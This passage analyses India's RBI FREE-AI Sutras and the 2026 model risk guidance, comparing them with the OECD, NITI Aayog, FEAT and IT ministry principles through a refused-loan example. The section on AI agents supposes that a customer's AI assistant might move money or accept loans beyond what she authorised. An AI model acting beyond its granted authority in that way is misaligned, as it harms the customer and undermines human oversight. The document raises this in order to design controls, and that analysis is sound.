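| Used interpretation tools such as SHAP or LIME | 15% | 19 |
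| Monitored performance in real time | 14% | 18 |

These figures predate the Sutras, so they show where firms started, not their compliance. Some are less alarming than they look, because many firms used simple rule-based systems, which staff can understand without SHAP, and some were still developing their first system. The low figure for audit logs is harder to excuse, because without a log the tailor's bank might be unable to reconstruct why it refused her, however simple its model. The firms that tested for bias did so only during development, so they would have missed a fault that began when customers changed apps.

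### The model risk guidance

The RBI has since turned parts of these Sutras into supervisory expectations. It published draft guidance on model risk on 24 June 2026, took comments for a month and issued the final version on 3 December. The guidance covers all kinds of models, whether or not they use AI, and applies to firms from the largest banks to rural co-operatives.

According to EconoTimes, the final guidance holds firms accountable for the outcomes of models they obtain from outside, as in Sutra 5. Firms should have such a model independently validated even if the provider has already validated or certified it. The tailor's bank could not rely on a certificate showing that the model predicts defaults well across India. It would have to arrange its own tests, which might reveal that the vendor's sales data was incomplete. This will burden small lenders that buy models because they lack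 the staff to build them.

The board's risk management committee should approve any model that the bank rates as high-risk. Directors would approve the model as a whole, not individual decisions such as the tailor's refusal, but the bank could no longer claim that its leaders did not know about the model. The Reserve Bank of India's June draft went further towards naming individuals. Under its paragraph 22, a firm's inventory should list each model's owner, developer, validator and approver.

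The final guidance also adds detail to Sutra 2. People should be able to intervene in an AI system, override it, suspend it or deactivate it. They should review its decisions for anomalies, and firms should address automation bias and decision fatigue. In June, Business Today's *RBI wants banks to have an AI ‘kill switch’* (2026) focused on the power to shut a model down at once. That power would protect the next shopkeeper but would not help the tailor, whom the bank has already refused. She needs someone to override the decision, or the bank to review its past refusals once it finds the fault. In paragraph 4.4.74, the committee similarly wanted auditors to confirm that firms can "stop, pause or unwind" AI-driven processes.

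The draft was more flexible than Sutra 6 about understandability. Under paragraph 54, firms should set higher thresholds for explainability where a model significantly affects customers. But if a model could not be fully explained, a firm could still use it with extra safeguards, such as more testing, limits on its use and ways to corroborate its results. This is a reasonable compromise for fraud detection, where an opaque model may catch more fraud. It suits lending less well, because an applicant cannot correct an error that nobody can identify. The draft also repeated the gap in Sutra 2, because paragraph 59, on telling people that they are dealing with AI and offering them human help, covered only models that interact with customers or other outside users.

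The guidance is not binding, unlike the RBI's Directions. In the draft, the RBI wrote that the guidance was "intended to assist" firms and that a Direction would prevail if the two conflicted. The draft used "should" for almost every expectation and set no penalties. The final version is also guidance, and EconoTimes also used "should" in reporting most of its expectations. A firm that falls short of the guidance therefore does not breach a binding rule unless a Direction covers the same point.

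Firms are unlikely to treat the draft guidance as optional, though. The RBI's press release (2026) described its contents as "regulatory expectations", and a bank that ignores its supervisor's expectations can expect to be questioned about it at the next inspection. The Data Security Council of India, an industry body, read the draft similarly. In its *Brief on RBI's Draft Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management* (2026), the council told its members that vendor contracts "must" include technical documentation and audit rights, where the RBI had written "should".

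### AI agents

The committee expected AI agents, which can carry out tasks by themselves, to reach Indian finance. In paragraph 2.1.8, it imagined an agent that negotiates with several lenders' AI systems on behalf of a small business and completes the transaction in real time.

The June draft suited single models better than agents. The RBI defined a model as a system that takes in data, processes it and produces results, and wanted validators to check that the model suits its intended use. This approach works well for the model that produces the tailor's credit score. But an agent may take a dozen steps and choose different ones each time, so the combination could do something nobody intended even if every component passed validation.

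This objection is weaker for agents that a bank runs itself. The draft's definition included applications that materially affect decisions, and under paragraph 52 a firm should consider a model's autonomy when rating its risk. A customer's own agent is harder to cover, because the draft applied to models that a regulated entity uses, and a bank has neither chosen nor validated an assistant that the tailor installed on her phone. Sutra 5 is similarly hard to apply because it holds the "entities deploying AI" accountable, and here that could mean the software company, which the RBI may not supervise, or even the tailor.

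Deputy Governor Swaminathan J. discussed this problem in a speech that the RBI published on 7 December 2026, four days after the final guidance. According to IANS's *Protect customers in era of agentic AI, RBI Dy Governor urges banks* (2026), he asked whether a customer who tells an AI assistant to analyse her monthly spending has also authorised it to buy things or move money. He also asked how a bank can distinguish a payment the customer wanted from one an agent made with her genuine credentials. Existing fraud checks look largely for impostors, but here the agent uses the customer's real login details.

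In keeping with Sutra 3, Swaminathan did not want banks to resist greater autonomy for AI agents, but he said they must think beyond conventional model governance. They need to establish what an agent may do, enforce those limits, and give customers ways to monitor, restrict or revoke its authority. Institutions may delegate tasks to technology, he said, but "they cannot delegate responsibility for the consequences". With these controls, the tailor could let her agent collect loan offers but not accept them. A lender that received an acceptance from the agent would have to check with her before paying out.

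## How the Sutras compare with the OECD and other AI principles

Other bodies had published AI principles before the committee did. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose 38 members are mostly wealthy democracies, adopted the first intergovernmental set in May 2019 and last revised it in May 2024. India is not a member, but it belongs to the G20, whose leaders welcomed principles drawn from the OECD text in June 2019. India was also a founding member of the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an initiative grounded in the OECD principles, according to the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance*. The committee cited the OECD text in paragraph 3.1.1 of its report.

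### The OECD AI Principles

The OECD's *Recommendation of the Council on Artificial Intelligence* (2019) contains five values-based principles. They are meant for everyone with a stake in AI, and above all for those who build or run it:

- Inclusive growth, sustainable development and well-being (1.1): AI should benefit people and the planet, for instance by reducing inequality.
- The rule of law, human rights and democratic values, including fairness and privacy (1.2): organisations should respect these throughout a system's life and allow for human oversight.
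- Transparency and explainability (1.3): people should know when they are dealing with AI, and those it affects should be able to understand and challenge its output.
- Robustness, security and safety (1.4): systems should work properly even under foreseeable misuse, and people should be able to override, repair or retire one that risks undue harm.
- Accountability (1.5): each organisation should answer for its AI according to its role, keep results traceable and manage risks at every stage.

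Under five further recommendations, governments should invest in research (2.1), foster shared resources such as data and computing power (2.2), adopt policies that help AI move from research into use (2.3), prepare workers for changes in the labour market (2.4) and cooperate internationally (2.5). The OECD text is not legally binding, but countries that adhere to it make a political commitment to do their best to implement it. The RBI made no such commitment when it published the Sutras.

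| Sutra | Nearest OECD text | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| 1: Trust is the Foundation | The preamble | The OECD treats trustworthy AI as the aim of the whole text, not as a separate principle |
| 2: People First | 1.2 on oversight, 1.3 on knowing about AI, 1.4 on override | Sutra 2 gives people final authority; the OECD wants oversight and override appropriate to the context |
| 3: Innovation over Restraint | 2.1 and 2.3 | The OECD directs these at governments and does not rank innovation above caution |
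| 4: Fairness and Equity | 1.1 on inclusion, 1.2 on non-discrimination | The OECD places fairness among human rights and democratic values; Sutra 4 adds access to financial services |
| 5: Accountability | 1.5 | Sutra 5 makes the deploying firm fully accountable; the OECD divides accountability by role |
| 6: Understandable by Design | 1.3 | The OECD includes the people affected; Sutra 6 names only the deploying firm |
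| 7: Safety, Resilience, and Sustainability | 1.4, and 1.1 on the environment | Sutra 7 adds early warnings and energy efficiency; the OECD adds repair and safe retirement |

Some of the overlap dates only from 2024, when the OECD added the provision on overriding and retiring harmful systems and its explicit reference to environmental sustainability.

On accountability, Sutra 5 is better for customers such as the tailor, who only has to deal with her bank. Under the OECD's wording, she might have to work out whether the bank or one of its suppliers was at fault.

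### Innovation as a value

The OECD's five values do not include innovation by firms. The closest passages are recommendations that governments fund research, provide controlled environments for testing AI, and review their rules to encourage "innovation and competition for trustworthy AI". The committee made similar proposals. It recommended a sandbox where firms can develop AI systems before launching them (Recommendation 2) and, in the discussion before Recommendation 3, suggested that the RBI set aside an initial ₹5,000 crore (₹50 billion) for shared infrastructure and innovation.

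The preamble to the OECD principles also supports innovation, calling for policies that preserve the economic incentives to innovate. But the OECD asks governments to promote innovation, while the Sutras ask banks. Governments may need encouragement because they are blamed when a new technology goes wrong and get little credit when it succeeds. A bank already has a commercial reason to adopt a profitable model, so a principle that favours innovation encourages it to do what it may already be inclined to do. The committee could reply that Indian firms were hesitant, as the RBI's staff found when they asked about generative AI for customers.

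The texts also differ on priority. The OECD describes its principles as complementary and wants readers to consider them as a whole. The committee said much the same about the Sutras, but ranked responsible innovation above caution when other things are equal. That condition is narrow, so the practical difference is smaller than the title of Sutra 3 implies.

Under the OECD's recommendation 2.4, governments should support workers displaced by AI. The committee proposed training and reskilling for employees who use AI, but none of its 26 recommendations deals with workers who lose their jobs to AI.

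### Human rights and privacy

The OECD's principle 1.2 lists dignity, personal autonomy, equality, privacy and labour rights, among other values. No Sutra mentions human rights or democracy, although the committee noted that the OECD's text promotes respect for both. Some omissions are easy to defend in a document about finance. For example, disinformation, which the OECD added in 2024, has little to do with credit scoring. Sutras 2 and 4 also protect some of the same interests in different words.

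Still, rights would protect customers in cases that the Sutras handle poorly. Suppose a lender uses an AI voice agent to make 20 calls a day to every borrower who misses a payment. The lender treats all these borrowers alike, so it does not discriminate, and it could argue that better repayment makes loans cheaper for everybody else. A borrower could object under the OECD's principles that the calls violate her dignity, but under the Sutras she would have to rely on the vaguer idea of "citizen interest" in Sutra 2.

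The absence of privacy from the Sutras is harder to explain. Firms in the RBI's survey named privacy among their major risks, and the committee itself warned in paragraph 2.2.14 of its report that AI systems often collect more data than they need, and that harmless-looking details can reveal something sensitive when combined.

In Recommendation 15, on privacy, the committee said firms should have controls on how they collect, access, use, keep and delete data for AI, and should comply with laws such as the Digital Personal Data Protection Act of 2023. In the accompanying discussion, it added that when firms use outside models, sensitive customer data should stay in secure environments that the firms control. This detail is more useful to a compliance officer than a one-line principle. But the Act offered little support at first because, according to the IT ministry's *India AI Governance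 Guidelines* (November 2025), the rules needed to bring it into force were still pending.

A lender can also comply with the law without respecting privacy. A borrower who badly needs a loan may agree to share her location history, and a privacy principle would give the lender a reason to ask whether it needs that history. The RBI's guidelines already restrict digital lending apps to necessary data, so the missing principle matters more in other areas, such as marketing.

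### Challenging a decision

Under the OECD's transparency principle, people affected by an AI system should get, where feasible and useful, a plain account of the data and reasoning behind a result. Anyone adversely affected by the result should also get information that lets them challenge it. Sutra 6 requires only that the firm using the system understand its outcomes.

The committee came closer to the OECD in its discussion of Recommendation 18, where it wanted customers to be able to complain to a person about an AI decision. This went further than the OECD's text, which provides for information but does not oblige anyone to reconsider the decision. The tailor whom the bank refused needs both, because the information would help her find out what went wrong and the complaint would help her get the bank to look again.

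### Trust as an aim

The OECD says in the preamble to its AI principles that trustworthiness is a key factor in how widely AI spreads, and it hopes to get firms to compete on it. The RBI committee made almost the same argument, saying that trust would speed up adoption and strengthen India's competitive edge.

The OECD, though, mostly writes of "trustworthy AI", which describes the system, whereas Sutra 1 concerns public trust, which is an attitude. The OECD's wording therefore avoids the problem that O'Neill's distinction raises for Sutra 1, which is that a lender could keep the public's trust by hiding a fault.

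The OECD treats trustworthiness as the overall aim and uses its five principles to set out what that requires, so it needs no separate definition. The RBI makes trust a Sutra of its own, which keeps boards' attention on it but means they must decide what it adds to the other six.

### NITI Aayog's principles of 2021

In February 2021, before the Sutras, the Indian government think tank NITI Aayog published *Principles for Responsible AI*, which it based on the country's Constitution. The seven principles were safety and reliability; equality; inclusivity and non-discrimination; privacy and security; transparency; accountability; and the protection and reinforcement of positive human values.

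The committee kept some form of the safety, accountability and transparency principles in NITI Aayog's list and merged equality and non-discrimination into Sutra 4. It added trust, human authority over AI, priority for innovation, and energy efficiency. It dropped privacy as a principle, along with the constitutional basis and the reference to positive human values. It mentioned the list in a single sentence, in paragraph 3.2.2, and did not discuss the differences there.

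NITI Aayog's older list was more specific about discrimination. It said AI should not deepen divisions such as those based on religion, caste, sex and place of birth or residence, and it called for affordable ways for people to contest adverse decisions. Sutra 4 refers only to "individuals or groups". Because a postcode in India can reveal caste or religion, lenders would have known where to start testing if the Sutra had named the groups.

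### Singapore's FEAT principles

The closest precedent from a financial regulator is the FEAT principles, published in November 2018 by the Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), the country's central bank and financial supervisor. FEAT stands for fairness, ethics, accountability and transparency. These four headings contain 14 short principles, most of them more concrete than the Sutras.

On fairness, a firm should not systematically disadvantage any group unless it can justify the decision, and it should be able to justify using personal attributes in a model. This leaves the firm to choose a measure of fairness and defend its choice.

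Under FEAT, firms are accountable for the models they buy as well as those they build, as they are under Sutra 5. Customers should also have channels to ask about a decision, appeal it and request a review. When reviewing a decision, the firm should consider any relevant, verified data the customer supplies. On request, it should explain what data it used and how the data affected the decision. The tailor needs almost exactly these things. The committee named FEAT in its survey of other countries' approaches, but left these details out of the Sutras.

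FEAT was voluntary, and MAS worked with the industry on a toolkit called Veritas to help firms apply it. In November 2025, MAS began consulting on guidelines for managing AI risk. Under the proposals, boards and senior managers would oversee AI, and firms would keep an inventory of their AI systems, assess how much each one matters, and apply controls throughout its life. Firms would have 12 months to adapt once MAS issued the guidelines. Singapore took seven years to move from principles to detailed draft guidelines. The RBI issued final model risk guidance less than 16 months after the Sutras, though that guidance covers all models, not only AI.

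### How the IT ministry adapted the Sutras

The Sutras spread beyond finance within three months. In November 2025, India's Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology published guidelines for AI in every sector, based on the same seven principles, with the same titles in the same order. The ministry's drafting group acknowledged the source and said it had "suitably adapted" the principles to apply across sectors and technologies.

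Four of the eight people who wrote the Sutras also sat on the drafting group, so this was not an independent endorsement. The four were Ravindran, who chaired the group, Singh, Ghosh and Matthan.

The *India AI Governance Guidelines* changed most of the Sutras' wording and, in places, their meaning. The largest change is to Sutra 5. The Guidelines drop the statement that deployers are "fully accountable" and the rule that nobody can delegate accountability to a model. Instead, developers and deployers are both accountable, to a degree that depends on their function, the risk of harm and the due diligence required of them. This is close to the OECD's division of accountability by role. It suits sectors where a developer may have far more control than the small business using its product, but it leaves an injured customer less certain whom to pursue.

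The ministry's group changed graded liability in a similar way. The FREE-AI committee wanted firms to compensate customers in full and graded only the supervisor's response, whereas the ministry's group graded responsibility, so a careful firm might owe less. The group also noted the committee's "tolerant" stance towards first failures but did not adopt it. It wrote that enforcement strategy was for each sector's regulator to decide, but that the rule of law was paramount.

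Sutra 2 became weaker but more realistic. People should now have final control "as far as possible", and the principle no longer includes the duty to tell them when they are dealing with AI. The guidelines give a good reason for the qualification. In high-speed algorithmic trading, nobody can review each decision in time, so automatic circuit breakers may work better.

Sutra 6 has improved and now says that explanations should, to the extent technically feasible, help users and regulators understand how a system works and what it means for the user. This still may not cover the tailor, because the user of a credit model is arguably the bank. The OECD's phrase "those affected by an AI system" includes her more clearly.

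The ministry's group kept Sutra 3's key sentence about responsible innovation and caution, but its version says that "AI governance frameworks" should encourage adoption. That moves the sutra closer to the OECD, which also asks governments to encourage it. In smaller changes, Sutra 1 now extends to trust that individuals will use AI responsibly, Sutra 4 mentions marginalised communities, and Sutra 7 recommends small, "lightweight" models.

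The Press Information Bureau's *India AI Governance Guidelines* (2026), a government summary from February, says people should retain "meaningful control" over AI wherever possible and drops the word "final". The RBI's version remains more relevant for banks, since the ministry's group left the finance ministry and the RBI to implement the framework in their sector.

### Are the principles too vague?

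The Oxford ethicist Brent Mittelstadt made the standard case against such lists in *Principles alone cannot guarantee ethical AI* (2019). He observed that they had converged on principles resembling the classic ones in medical ethics, but argued that this agreement was less valuable than it looked, because people can all endorse fairness while disagreeing about what it requires. Medicine can work with broad principles because doctors share the aim of helping the patient, have long-established professional norms, know from experience how to apply the principles, and face legal and professional sanctions. He argued that AI developers mostly lack these.

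The ministry's guidelines are further evidence that similar headings can hide disagreement. Two committees with four members in common used the same title, "Accountability", for different divisions of responsibility. If that can happen within one country in three months, similar headings in the OECD's list and the Sutras are weak evidence that the two agree.

The usual reply is that shared principles guide the more specific rules that come later. As evidence, the OECD points out that the European Union, the Council of Europe, the United States and the United Nations use its definition of an AI system and its account of the AI lifecycle in laws or guidance. India's national guidelines reproduce the definition word for word in their glossary. But a definition is among the most precise parts of the OECD's text, so its adoption is little evidence that the broad values guide rules too. The OECD's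 *Shaping a human-centric approach to artificial intelligence* adds that by May 2023 governments had reported more than 1,000 policy initiatives that follow the principles. These are self-reports, however, and a policy can easily follow a principle that rules out very little.

FEAT is better evidence for the reply, because MAS and the industry built a testing toolkit directly on it. The Sutras may be developing in the same way, and finance is a favourable field for putting principles into practice. Banks are not committed to their customers as doctors are to their patients, but a supervisor can inspect and penalise them, which answers one of Mittelstadt's four concerns. The committee's recommendations partly answer another by turning principles into tasks, such as updating an inventory of AI systems every six months.

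It is harder to show that the Sutras caused the rules that followed. The power to override AI appears in both Sutra 2 and the RBI's model risk guidance, but the OECD's principles had included it since 2024. Firms' responsibility for outside models also resembles the RBI's older outsourcing rules, which keep a bank liable for work it hands to others.

The objection also applies to some Sutras more than others. Sutra 5 rules out blaming a vendor's model for a mistake, and a supervisor can tell when a bank is using that excuse. Sutra 4 is much harder for a supervisor to apply, because a lender can pick whichever measure of fairness its model meets, and the RBI's June 2026 draft left that choice with the lender.
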